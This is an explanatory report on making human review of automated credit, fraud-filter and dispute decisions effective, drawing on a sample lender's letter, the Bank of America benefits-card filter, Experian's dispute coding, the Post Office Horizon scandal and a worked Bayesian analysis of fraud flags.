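> On 12 November 2026 you asked us to review our refusal of your loan application. You said that the two debts in your credit report were not yours. I read your letter and the tenancy agreement you sent, and I contacted both companies. I had the power to approve your application.
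>
> You were right about the first debt. Brightline Mobile confirmed that the £230 belongs to another person with your name. We no longer count it, and we have asked Ridgeway Credit Bureau to remove it from your report.
>
> I do not agree about the second debt, £95 owed to Vale Energy. You said that you had moved out before the period on the bill. The bill covers March and April 2026, and your tenancy agreement runs until 30 April.
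>
> Without the Brightline debt, your score rises from 390 to 450. We lend to people who score 530 or more, so our refusal stands. Without the Vale Energy debt as well, you would score 540 and we would approve the loan. If you can show that you left before March, for example with a final meter reading, please send it to me and I will look at your application again.
>
> This is our final response. If you disagree, you can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service within six months of the date of this letter. Sending us new evidence does not extend that deadline.
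>
> Priya Shah, 01632 960 147

Alan can see that Shah read his documents, because she tells him what they proved and what they didn't. She answers each objection and admits that the lender was wrong about one debt, although it still refuses him the loan. He also knows which document could change her mind. If the lender had only confirmed its refusal, he might have sent the same tenancy agreement to the ombudsman and lost again.

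If Alan had accepted the facts and objected to the rule, Shah would have had to explain why the lender counts a £95 debt so heavily. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people who want to contest a decision need to know the reasons for building and using the system, as well as why they got their own result. Shah may not know the reasons behind the rule, so the lender should write them down when it adopts the rule.

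If an American bank rejects a claim about a payment and takes back provisional credit, Regulation E requires it to explain its findings in writing and tell the customer that she can ask for the documents it relied on. The bank must also tell her the date and amount of the withdrawal. For five business days after the notice, it must honour cheques and regular payments to others without charging her for any overdraft the withdrawal causes. A customer who has already spent the £400 on rent needs to see the warning about the withdrawal at the top of the letter.

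When a bank can't disclose its reasons because it suspects a crime, it can still list the documents it received from the customer and confirm that the reviewer read them. In Britain it should also remind the customer that the ombudsman can see the confidential evidence.

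## Making human review able to change the outcome

Priya Shah could clear the Brightline debt from Alan Moss's application because she had the power to approve his loan, the time to read his tenancy agreement and a way to contact both companies. Without these, she would probably have seen the same two debts on his credit report and confirmed the refusal.

The ICO's draft guidance says that when a customer asks for human intervention, the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, training in the system's limits and risks, and access to the original facts. She should also consider any new evidence from the customer, and the firm should record how she reviewed the case. A firm can formally adopt all of these measures and still have reviewers who almost never change a decision.

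Managers can take away a reviewer's authority without changing her job description. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025). The publication also describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. Employees were supposed to check the debt notices, but their targets were based on the number they issued, and many processed them without a proper review. A bank could create similar pressure by letting a reviewer confirm a freeze with one click but requiring a manager's signature to lift it.

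Training fails when it leaves reviewers with the wrong idea of the system. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of German consumer lending, found that some staff overestimated their bank's software, calling it AI when managers explained that it followed simple rules. An employee who thinks the software has learnt from millions of borrowers may hesitate to overrule it, even when it is only applying a rule her own managers wrote. The EDPS recommends training reviewers with examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias.

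Access to the original facts is of little use if those facts are wrong. Alan's credit report showed the £230 debt, and Shah found the mistake only by asking Brightline. Other facts never reach the file. A banking expert told Züger and colleagues that online loan applications may have no free-text field where applicants can explain unusual finances.

Firms can also ignore new evidence they receive. According to ProPublica, the credit bureaus did not address the documents that Rebecca Sheppard sent with her complaint about her ex-husband's student loan. A good review record would expose this by listing the documents the reviewer opened, the people contacted and the reviewer's answer to each objection, rather than saying only "reviewed, decision upheld". The firm should require equally detailed reasons for upholding a decision and for changing it. If only a reversal requires a written explanation,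 a tired reviewer has a reason to uphold the decision.

### The time a review takes

If TransUnion's 171 dispute workers had each worked 2,000 hours in 2021 and handled all 38 million disputed items themselves, they would have had about 32 seconds per item.

TransUnion's employees probably didn't handle every item. Software may have dealt with many of them, and an employee can sometimes settle several items by looking at one file. If employees handled only one item in ten, they had a little over five minutes for each. We therefore can't tell from this calculation how long they spent on a typical dispute, but they could not have examined most of the items with any care. Spending ten minutes on every item would have required about 3,170 workers, more than 18 times as many as the company had.

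A firm can do the calculation in reverse before it sets up a review team. Suppose a case like Alan's takes half an hour, including the calls to both companies. A reviewer with six hours a day for casework can finish 12. If the firm receives 300 such disputes a day, it needs 25 reviewers, plus cover for holidays and illness. If it hires only five, each case gets six minutes, and reviewers are likely to drop the calls first.

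### When reviewers agree too easily

Even reviewers with enough time may accept a wrong answer from software. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became significantly less accurate. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have started to worry that their own staff may stop noticing mistakes by models that are usually right.

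Explaining the software's answer to the reviewer doesn't reliably help. In another experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for invented patients were less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. A loan reviewer could make the same mistake with reason codes. "Debt in collection" sounds like a sensible ground for refusing Joan Petrie, but it doesn't show whether the debt is hers.

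Frequent agreement does not prove automation bias, though. An audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was right 95% of the time, careful officers would have agreed with it about that often. The figure is worrying only if officers followed the system when it was wrong.

A reviewer who often overrides the software can do worse than one who always agrees with it. Suppose the software gets 80 of 100 cases right. A reviewer who always agrees also gets 80 right. A second reviewer overrides 20 decisions at random, reversing about 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and ends up with about 68 right. A third also overrides 20, but 14 of those were wrong, so she ends up with 88 right. The second and third reviewers have the same override rate, so that rate alone doesn't show whether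 a reviewer improves accuracy.

### The European Commission's experiment

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission tested how professionals use advice in lending and hiring, and found that they acted more like the second reviewer than the first. The researchers first had 528 ordinary adults in Italy and Germany play the applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. On average they solved 61 sums and repaid 108 units.

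The researchers used these results to train software that predicted which applicants would do well. The version they called fair used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The generic version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, about half from banking and half from human resources, each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some saw no recommendations, while others saw recommendations from either the fair AI or the generic AI. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Bankers earned money based on how much a chosen applicant had repaid, and human-resources staff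 based on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved.

Even when the AI recommended an applicant as strongly as it could, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The table compares participants' choices with the AI's recommendations.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: average repayment by chosen applicants | 109 | 107 | 110 |
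| Average repayment if they had followed the AI | – | 115 | 120 |
| Human resources: average sums solved by chosen applicants | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Average sums if they had followed the AI | – | 61 | 65 |

Without AI, participants chose applicants no better than chance, and the AI recommendations didn't improve their choices. Removing gender and nationality made the fair AI less accurate than the generic one. The gap between the AI and the participants may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the software on a separate set of applicants.

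Participants also failed to filter out the discrimination. Those without AI tended to favour women and Germans, although the bankers among them showed neither preference on average. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI shifted choices towards men, most clearly among male participants, who went from favouring women to favouring men. It also increased the bias against Italian applicants, with a larger effect among Italian participants, who had shown no such bias without AI. The fair AI left the German participants' bias against Italians unchanged.

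Participants absorbed the AI's bias even though they followed its advice so loosely. Suppose the AI recommends the man in 80 of 100 choices between a man and a woman, and participants follow it 55% of the time whatever it recommends. They choose the man in 44 of those 80 cases and in 9 of the other 20, which makes 53 men and 47 women. Overriding at random weakens the bias but can't remove it. Participants would have had to override the discriminatory recommendations more often than the others, and they were equally likely to follow either AI.

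Participants were also influenced by their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant, which the researchers had asked about before the choices began. These preferences affected their choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper by the same researchers, concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject software's advice even when it is better than their own judgment.

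Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it. Despite the warning, participants rated the two AIs as equally fair. A bank therefore can't find out whether its reviewers are independent by asking them. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

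Unlike reviewers handling a dispute, participants in the experiment could not phone an applicant, read a payslip or discover that a debt belonged to somebody else. They could only assess the same few characteristics that the software had already used, and the software did this better than they did.

### Exceptions in German consumer lending

Loan officers often have information that the software lacks. Züger and colleagues interviewed 19 experts, ten of them employees of lenders, about consumer loans of up to roughly €1 million. The lenders' software combines the bank's own data with an outside credit score and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means that the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan and red that she should refuse it. Yellow means the result is inconclusive, so the adviser passes the case to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely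 independently.

Staff can also bypass this route entirely. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the software treated him as having no income. Another interviewee recalled an employee who processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. The researchers call this special-case handling and recommend that lenders allow it.

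The same freedom lets employees refuse people for poor reasons. An adviser to business customers said that colleagues in the credit department sometimes rejected a sound customer because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted. A financial researcher had heard of a lender that would turn down a consumer loan if the employee had "a bad gut feeling", even when everything else looked good. Employees also have a reason to make generous exceptions if their bonuses depend on loan volume, or to make none if they fear being blamed for a default.

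The interviews don't show whether the exceptions were good decisions, because the researchers did not follow the loans. At LendingClub, employees' reviews helped predict defaults, apparently because the employees had learnt something the algorithm had missed. This fits the Commission's result, though the two settings differ in many other ways. Reviewers seem to help when they add facts the software lacked, and may do harm when they only weigh the facts it already had differently.

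### Before or after the score

If that is right, a reviewer should start with the disputed fact. Joan's reviewer would first see Joan's objection, her evidence and the entry from Ridgeway Credit Bureau, but not her score. The reviewer would contact Northway Mobile and write down whether the £412 debt was Joan's before opening the score and the reasons for the refusal. The software would then recalculate the score without the debt, giving 535, and Joan would get her loan.

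The EDPS says that recording a judgment before seeing the software's answer can reduce automation bias, and points to radiology, where some clinicians already work this way. The bank can also learn from these records. If reviewers often write "not her debt" and then change their minds after seeing a low score, the score is influencing their answer to a question it has no bearing on.

Hiding the score makes the review take longer, and the reviewer may spend an hour on an entry that made no difference to the decision. She also still knows that the system decided against the customer, because the customer disputed the decision. And if the bank asked her to judge from the file whether Joan would repay, her first answer might be no better than those of the Commission's unaided bankers. The bank can avoid most of these problems by showing her which entries affected the decision, but not their weights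 or the score, and asking for a provisional answer only about the disputed facts.

The reviewer still needs the power to override the recalculated score. Correcting the entries would not help the man with the severance payment, because every entry about him was accurate. In a case like his, she should name the fact that the formula leaves out and explain why it matters. This makes it harder to override the score on a gut feeling and easier for a colleague to check her decision.

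### A different reviewer, or a second one

A bank that freezes an account could give the dispute to the fraud team that runs the filter or to an employee elsewhere in the bank. The fraud team knows common fraud methods and can read the alerts, but it may also have chosen the rule that flagged the customer, and its managers may judge it by how much fraud it stops. An employee outside the team has less reason to defend the decision, but she may also understand the case less well and rely on the fraud team to explain it, which would make her review less independent.

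The case for an outsider rests mainly on this reasoning about motives, because the experiment about Kim's loan measured how fair a new decision-maker seemed, not how accurate one would be. A bank could test whether outsiders are more accurate by randomly assigning similar disputes to the two kinds of reviewer and having a panel check the results. The outsider should in any case have her own access to the evidence and a manager with no fraud target.

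Adding a second reviewer requires a rule for when the two disagree. Suppose each reviewer reverses 60% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones, and that they make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for changing the decision | Wrong decisions reversed | Right decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 5% |
| Either of two reviewers can reverse it | 84% | 10% |
| Both reviewers must agree to reverse it | 36% | 0.3% |
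| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 65% | 0.7% |

A second reviewer can therefore make it harder for a customer to get a mistake corrected. A bank that requires a manager's signature for reversals, but not for refusals, has chosen the option in the third row, perhaps unintentionally. Requiring the signature might be reasonable before the bank releases £50,000 of possibly stolen money, but it makes less sense for a frozen account with £300 of wages in it.

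The third reviewer improves both figures compared with a single reviewer, but the bank has to pay for more reviews. If 300 of 1,000 disputed decisions are wrong, the first two reviewers will disagree about 210 of the 1,000, which brings the total to 2,210 reviews instead of 1,000. If the bank has a fixed number of staff, each review gets less than half the time.

The weak point in these figures is the assumption that reviewers make errors independently. Two people who read the same false credit report will tend to miss the same error, and if they always do, the second adds nothing. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence from those who work in parallel. A second reviewer working in sequence can check the first one's reasoning but may simply agree with it. Reviewers working in parallel don't know each other's answers, which protects their independence but prevents them from learning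 from each other. A bank could have two people review a case in parallel and discuss it only if they disagree.

### Specialists for hard cases

The German yellow light sends the least certain cases to an analyst, who has the most expertise and real discretion over the decision. Analysts don't have to spend time on applications that an adviser can settle. Züger and colleagues recommend this approach as a model for other complex decisions.

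A traffic-light system depends on the software correctly flagging uncertain decisions. Joan scored 445 against a cut-off of 530, so the system would probably have shown red. The stranger's debt had pushed her score so far below the cut-off that the wrong decision looked certain. Sorting cases by closeness to the cut-off would send the specialist an applicant who scored 528 on accurate data, but not Joan.

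The customer's objection is a better guide in such cases. A lender could send a dispute to a specialist if the customer says that the record belongs to someone else, describes income that the form couldn't record, or challenges the rule itself. Front-line reviewers should also be able to refer any case they don't understand, without it counting against their targets. The danger is that cases will queue for specialists. A generalist who answers in a day may be more use to a customer with frozen wages than a specialist who takes three weeks to give an excellent answer.

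### An assistant that gathers evidence

A reviewer spends much of her half hour finding documents. An AI assistant could collect them before she starts. For Alan's case, it might place the Vale Energy bill beside his tenancy agreement, mark the dates on both and draft a question to Brightline. It would not suggest whether to approve the loan. Shah would then have more time for the part of the review that needs judgment.

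The Commission's interviewees might welcome this. They were most willing to use AI to analyse data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge qualities such as an applicant's performance in an interview. This is evidence of what professionals would accept, but it doesn't show that they would make better decisions.

An assistant can steer a reviewer without recommending anything. If it puts three missed payments at the top of the page and the customer's explanation at the bottom, the reviewer may reach the conclusion the layout implies. It may also leave out the one letter that matters. The EDPS similarly notes that software that advises people has already made a series of choices about which data are relevant by the time it produces an output.

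The bank can reduce the risk by giving the reviewer the customer's own words in full and linking each extracted fact to the page it came from. The assistant should also list what it looked for and failed to find. If two dates differ, it should report the difference without calling the customer's story inconsistent. To test these measures, the bank could give some reviewers the assistant's bundle and others the raw file for the same cases, including a few in which the assistant missed a decisive document.

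### Planting known errors

Airports test whether screeners notice rare threats by using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage at unpredictable times. The software immediately shows the screener whether she caught or missed each one. The EDPS suggests using this technique to keep people attentive when they oversee automated decisions.

A bank could do the same with invented disputes. It would write 50 cases in which the original decision was wrong, place them among the real ones over several weeks and count how many the reviewers corrected. If they corrected 30, their detection rate would be 60%. The usual formula for the margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), gives about 14 percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 46% and 74%. If the same team corrected 35 of another 50 after a training course, the bank could not yet say that the course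 had worked, because the improvement could easily be due to chance. Testing with 200 cases would halve the margin to about seven points.

The 50 cases are far too few to rank individual reviewers. If ten reviewers receive five each, a reviewer who finds two of her five and one who finds four may be equally good. The bank should use the results to improve the procedure and to give each reviewer feedback on her own cases, which the Commission's participants said they lacked.

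The bank also has to plant cases in which the original decision was right but the customer's objection sounds convincing. Otherwise a reviewer who reversed every decision would get a perfect score. The bank should also sort the results by type of error, because the overall success rate of 60% doesn't show how reviewers did on each type. The 30 successes might include all 20 cases where the debt belonged to someone else but only 10 of the 30 cases where a rule was badly set. Customers harmed by a bad rule would then have had a one-in-three chance of getting the right answer.

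Invented cases take time away from real customers, so the bank should allow for them when it sets staffing levels. They may also overstate how well reviewers usually catch mistakes, because planting errors makes mistakes more common and could keep reviewers more alert than in an ordinary week. The people who write the cases can include only the kinds of mistake they have thought of, so to find other kinds, the bank needs an independent check on a sample of real disputes, including the ones its reviewers upheld.

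## Weighing the customer's account against the system's record

Someone who plants an invented dispute to test reviewers knows the right answer. In a real dispute over a cash withdrawal, the reviewer may have only the system's log and the customer's statement that she never made it. Automation bias may lead the reviewer to side with the log, and the reviewer's employer often has its own reasons to prefer that result.

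### Why organisations trust their own systems

A computer record deserves to be taken seriously because software made it at the time, before anyone had a reason to dispute it, while the customer relies on memory and gains if the bank believes her. But a withdrawal log shows only when a machine paid out and which card it read, not who was using it. People who call the log objective often treat it as evidence of facts that the machine never recorded.

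Some customers also make false claims. During the pandemic, identity thieves stole from Americans who held genuine benefit cards. But according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, a significant number of criminals also obtained benefits themselves and then falsely reported errors to get more money. American Banker reports that the CFPB cited abuse by credit-repair firms and social media influencers when it changed its complaint portal in June 2026, after complaints had more than doubled in a year.

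But false claims don't explain everything that firms attribute to them. Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in customers' favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025, according to a ProPublica analysis republished in Daily Kos' *Credit bureaus are leaving more mistakes on frustrated consumers’ reports*. If complaints about Experian had doubled, roughly in line with the total, and every additional one was false, the rate should have fallen only to about 10%. The drop coincided with deep cuts at the CFPB, and Equifax, which had just agreed to a CFPB (2025) order on its handling of disputes, showed no similar decline. The timing doesn't prove that Experian relaxed its efforts because oversight had weakened. Experian told ProPublica that it investigates all legitimate complaints, but it did not answer specific questions about the fall.

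Checking a customer's claim also costs money. An employee may need half an hour to watch camera footage or phone an employer, while software can reject the claim for almost nothing.

A firm that admits one fault may expose many others. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of taxpayers' money trying to stop subpostmasters, who run its branches, from proving that its Horizon software caused shortfalls in their accounts. It probably spent so much partly because a defeat would cast doubt on every other shortfall that Horizon had reported.

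In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which a listener believes a speaker less than she deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. One of Fricker's main examples comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man, despite strong evidence of his innocence.

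Fricker's term "testimonial injustice" fits a reviewer who doubts a customer because she is poor, foreign or out of work. It fits less well when a bank doubts everyone whose payment meets a certain condition, because the bank may have overestimated its filter's accuracy, and Fricker does not count innocent mistakes. Some people use the term more loosely for any customer who is believed less than the evidence warrants. The narrow meaning is more useful to a firm because the two problems need different remedies. A prejudiced reviewer needs retraining or a different job, while a bank that overrates its filter needs to find out how often the filter is wrong.

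### How Bank of America replaced investigation with a filter

In 2020 Bank of America had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment and other benefits onto prepaid debit cards. When a cardholder reported a transfer she had not authorised, the bank had to investigate. Until late September 2020 its employees could compare the transaction's location with her home and habits, review footage from the bank's own cash machines and contact her for more information. These details come from a July 2022 CFPB consent order, whose findings the bank neither admitted nor denied.

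Claims surged over the summer. From 28 September the bank ran them through a new fraud filter with three indicators, which the order does not name. If a claim met any of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred and skipped the other checks. It also generally froze the account, so the cardholder could not spend her remaining benefits or receive new ones. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would reject some honest claims.

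Cardholders went without their benefits for weeks, and sometimes months. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

The bank also applied the filter to claims it had already investigated and paid. In California, it took back the money for more than 11,000 claims made between April and September 2020. It let the three indicators outweigh whatever its employees had found before approving those claims, even if they had watched camera footage. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for cardholders who asked it to reconsider.

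Californians couldn't report an unauthorised transfer to the bank online or at a branch. Average waits for its telephone claims team, which served cardholders nationwide, were nearly two hours in May and June 2020 and over an hour that autumn. The bank's rejection letters did not mention that it had also frozen the account. In December it began sending separate letters about the freezes, but these went out several days after the freezes took effect, and some cardholders never received one.

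A Californian who discovered the freeze generally had to prove her identity to the state's Employment Development Department instead of the bank. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee. In August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. The bank met with the department dozens of times that summer but did not mention the filter before switching it on. Some of the bank's phone agents wrongly told callers that the department had ordered the freeze.

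Until 18 March 2021, the bank waived this requirement only if a complaint of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a legal aid group, a private lawyer or the media. A cardholder who phoned the bank herself with the same story still had to go to the department. Here the bank's response depended on who was speaking, which comes closer to testimonial injustice, although the CFPB made no finding of prejudice.

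From that date the bank blocked cards instead of freezing accounts, and cardholders could lift the block and get back their remaining money by proving their identity to the bank itself. This didn't resolve the disputed transfers, because a passport can't show who made a withdrawal. Until 8 June 2021, the bank still used the filter alone to reject claims.

The bank rejected about 188,000 claims without further inquiry. Under the order's definitions, this figure covers only people whose claims the bank rejected incorrectly, so the filter must have rejected more. The figure also can't be read as a count of honest customers, because the order excludes from compensation anyone a state later finds ineligible for benefits. The order doesn't give the total number of rejections, so the filter's error rate is unknown.

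The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it $125 million more. The CFPB's order also forbids the bank to reject a claim or freeze an account solely because of an automated fraud filter. The bank must consider all relevant information, including its own records, and let Californians verify their identity at its branches. The ban covers only prepaid cards for unemployment benefits. The bank may still treat a filter's result as one piece of evidence, which is sensible when criminals are filing false claims.

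### Credit disputes reduced to a code

When a customer disputes an entry, American credit bureaus usually contact only the furnisher that supplied it. The CFPB's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), which began its lawsuit against Experian, describes how Experian handles disputes, typically more than a million a month. If the customer sends documents, an employee first decides whether they are conclusive enough to correct the file immediately. In most cases Experian doesn't correct it at that point, but fills in a one-page form and sends it to the furnisher through a web platform called e-OSCAR.

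The form identifies the customer and shows the account as it currently appears. A three-digit code gives the type of dispute, sometimes with a short description, and Experian can attach the customer's documents. The furnisher replies with a two-digit code indicating that the entry is accurate, should be changed or should be deleted. The bureau and the furnisher typically have no other contact about the dispute.

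Asking the furnisher first is reasonable, because it should have the contract and the payment history. Codes also let both companies handle large numbers of disputes quickly. But the furnisher can only answer the objection it receives, and the CFPB alleges that Experian often sends the wrong one.

Suppose a lender agreed to accept $3,000 in full settlement of a customer's $5,000 debt, but her file still shows $2,000 outstanding. On Experian's website, she has to choose "Account paid in full" because the menu has no separate option for a settled debt. According to the complaint, Experian then sends the furnisher a code that disputes the account's status, although e-OSCAR has a code for settlements. If the status matches its own database, the furnisher might confirm the entry without checking whether the lender agreed to the settlement. Attaching the agreement could prompt the furnisher to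 check, but the CFPB says that Experian's employees sometimes fail to pass documents on.

Experian allegedly makes similar mistakes with letters and phone calls. When a customer says she has paid a debt, it sends a code meaning that she says the account is closed. It sometimes uses a code meaning that she gave no specific reason, even when she did.

The CFPB also alleges that Experian regularly accepts replies that cannot be true, such as an overdue amount larger than the whole debt, or a date showing that the customer first fell behind on a loan a month after she had paid it off. Experian allegedly altered some contradictory replies under preset rules until they looked consistent, without asking the furnisher what had happened. Altering an impossible reply destroys useful evidence, because the reply shows that something is wrong with the furnisher's data whether or not the customer is honest.

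A better check would often take little effort. If a customer says a court cancelled her debt in bankruptcy, Experian can look up the court record or check her file, which may already show the bankruptcy. The complaint alleges that Experian routinely does neither and relies on the furnisher's reply alone.

Consumer lawyers call this practice "parroting". In the National Consumer Law Center's *Experian Accused of Improperly Investigating Disputes, Threatening Consumers’ Access to Credit*, one of its lawyers says that the bureaus always defer to the furnisher. Even so, most people who disputed something in the FTC's study of credit reports got at least one change. Furnishers sometimes admit mistakes, and a bureau that copies their answers will then make the right correction. But when a furnisher is wrong and doesn't notice, the bureau leaves the error in place.

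Experian (2025) called the lawsuit "completely without merit" and said that it investigates every dispute thoroughly and does more than the law requires. It also argued that the CFPB's position contradicts earlier regulatory practice and court rulings.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (May 2025) allowed the CFPB to proceed with its claim that Experian relies too heavily on furnishers, but at that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's facts are correct. The judge also held that the CFPB, unlike a customer who sues, does not have to identify an inaccurate entry. The case can therefore test whether Experian's procedure was reasonable even where the disputed entries were accurate.

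The court dismissed three other claims as too late but allowed the CFPB to amend them. The CFPB twice revised its complaint, and in October 2025 the court refused Experian's latest request to dismiss claims. Experian filed its answer in November. As of July 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. The CFPB has meanwhile dropped six other credit-reporting cases, as Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026) notes, so its decision to continue this one is unusual.

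### When a log counts as proof

Banks sometimes reject a claim about a cash withdrawal because their log shows the right card and PIN. The simplest alternative explanation is that a thief watched the customer type her PIN and then stole the card, but there are also technical ones. *Chip and Skim* (2014), by Bond, Choudary and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, discusses Mr Gambin, a Maltese HSBC customer who disputed withdrawals from a cash machine in Majorca. HSBC said that someone must have used his card and PIN, and produced detailed log data.

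The researchers noticed a pattern in a number that the machine should have generated unpredictably for each withdrawal. They could see it only because they had the detailed data. They then showed that a criminal who could predict this number, and had brief access to a card, could collect authorisation codes from its chip and use them later elsewhere. The bank's log would look as if the real card had been in the machine. They did not prove that this had happened to Gambin, but nobody could rule it out from the log.

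Under EU and UK payment rules, a provider's record that a card was used is not necessarily enough by itself to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The word "necessarily" allows a bank to argue that its record is enough in a particular case, but the bank can't assume that a correct PIN always proves authorisation.

In the Horizon cases, the consequences of trusting a record were far worse. The software, supplied by Fujitsu, falsely showed money missing from Post Office branches. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, reports that prosecutors wrongly pursued around 1,000 people. Some went to prison, some lost everything, and some took their own lives. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid more than £1.7 billion in compensation to 14,000 people.

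The law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts now presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. According to the Expert Witness Institute, a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and the side relying on the record must then prove that it was sound. But a subpostmaster who saw only an unexplained shortfall on her screen had little chance of showing a possible malfunction, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records that might have revealed it.

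The government opened a call for evidence on reform in January 2025 and closed it that April. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, written later that year, described the presumption as still in force and called for urgent change. In 2026, after Keir Starmer's government had ended, the official page still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no outcome, so the presumption appears to still be law.

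Even a reform might miss some bank records. The Ministry of Justice wants it to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, and to exclude evidence that a device only captures or records. Horizon's shortfalls would clearly count as generated. A withdrawal log is harder to classify, because the machine recorded a PIN and software judged whether it was correct. The reform would also apply only to criminal trials, so it wouldn't cover a customer's civil claim to get her £400 back. Computer Weekly reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, has asked the government to consider similar safeguards for civil cases.

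### The chance that a disputing customer is guilty

A bank can estimate how far to trust a fraud flag. Suppose it screens 10,000 customers, 2% of whom are fraudsters, and its filter flags 90% of the fraudsters and 3% of the innocent customers. The filter then flags 180 of the 200 fraudsters and 294 of the 9,800 innocent customers, so 180 of the 474 flagged customers, or 38%, are fraudsters. An employee who knows only that the filter catches 90% of fraudsters might assume that a flagged customer is 90% likely to be one, which is more than twice the true figure.

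The bank freezes all 474 accounts and waits for customers to dispute the freeze. If 80% of the innocent customers and 20% of the fraudsters do so, the bank will receive disputes from about 235 innocent people and 36 fraudsters, so only 13% of those who dispute will be guilty. On these assumptions, the dispute itself is evidence of innocence, and a bank that rejected every dispute would be wrong about 235 times out of 271.

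The result depends on who disputes. If both groups do so at the same rate, the share of fraudsters stays at 38%, and the bank learns nothing from the fact that someone has complained. If the phone queue deters innocent customers, so that only 40% of them dispute while 80% of fraudsters do, the bank will hear from 118 innocent people and 144 fraudsters, and the fraudsters' share rises to 55%. Bank of America could have faced something like this, since criminals had a lot to gain from a false claim and honest cardholders spent hours on hold. A bank that makes disputes difficult can end up with a more suspicious-looking set of them and feel justified in rejecting them.

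In the first case, suppose the bank responds to the 271 disputes by running the same filter on the same data. The filter flags all 271 customers again. The chance that a given customer is guilty is still 13%, because the second run repeats the first result whether or not the customer is guilty.

Counting the second flag as fresh confirmation would be a mistake. A separate, equally accurate filter with errors independent of the first's would flag about 32 of the 36 fraudsters and 7 of the 235 innocent customers, so someone flagged by both would be 82% likely to be guilty. An employee who thinks "the system has now checked this twice" is in effect using 82% when she should be using 13%.

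The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, works with odds, which here means the number of guilty customers for each innocent one:

new odds = old odds × (share of guilty customers who would produce this evidence ÷ share of innocent customers who would)

The old odds are 36 to 235. If guilty and innocent customers are equally likely to produce a piece of evidence, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The table applies the rule to several things the bank might learn next. The percentages for each kind of evidence are invented, except in the two extreme cases already described.

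| What the bank learns | Innocent disputers who would produce this result | Guilty disputers who would | Chance of guilt, starting from 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same filter flags her again | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| A second filter using mostly the same data flags her | 80% | 95% | 15% |
| A fully independent filter flags her | 3% | 90% | 82% |
| She sends a payslip, and nobody checks it | 90% | 60% | 9% |
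| Her employer confirms the payslip | 90% | 2% | 0.3% |
| The bank can't get that confirmation | 10% | 98% | 60% |

An unchecked payslip is weak evidence, because many fraudsters can forge one. Confirmation from the employer almost settles the matter. When the bank can't confirm a payslip, as in the last row, its suspicion should rise sharply, but 40% of these customers are innocent, including some whose employer has closed or doesn't answer the phone. The bank should look for another kind of evidence before rejecting them.

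### Looking for independent evidence

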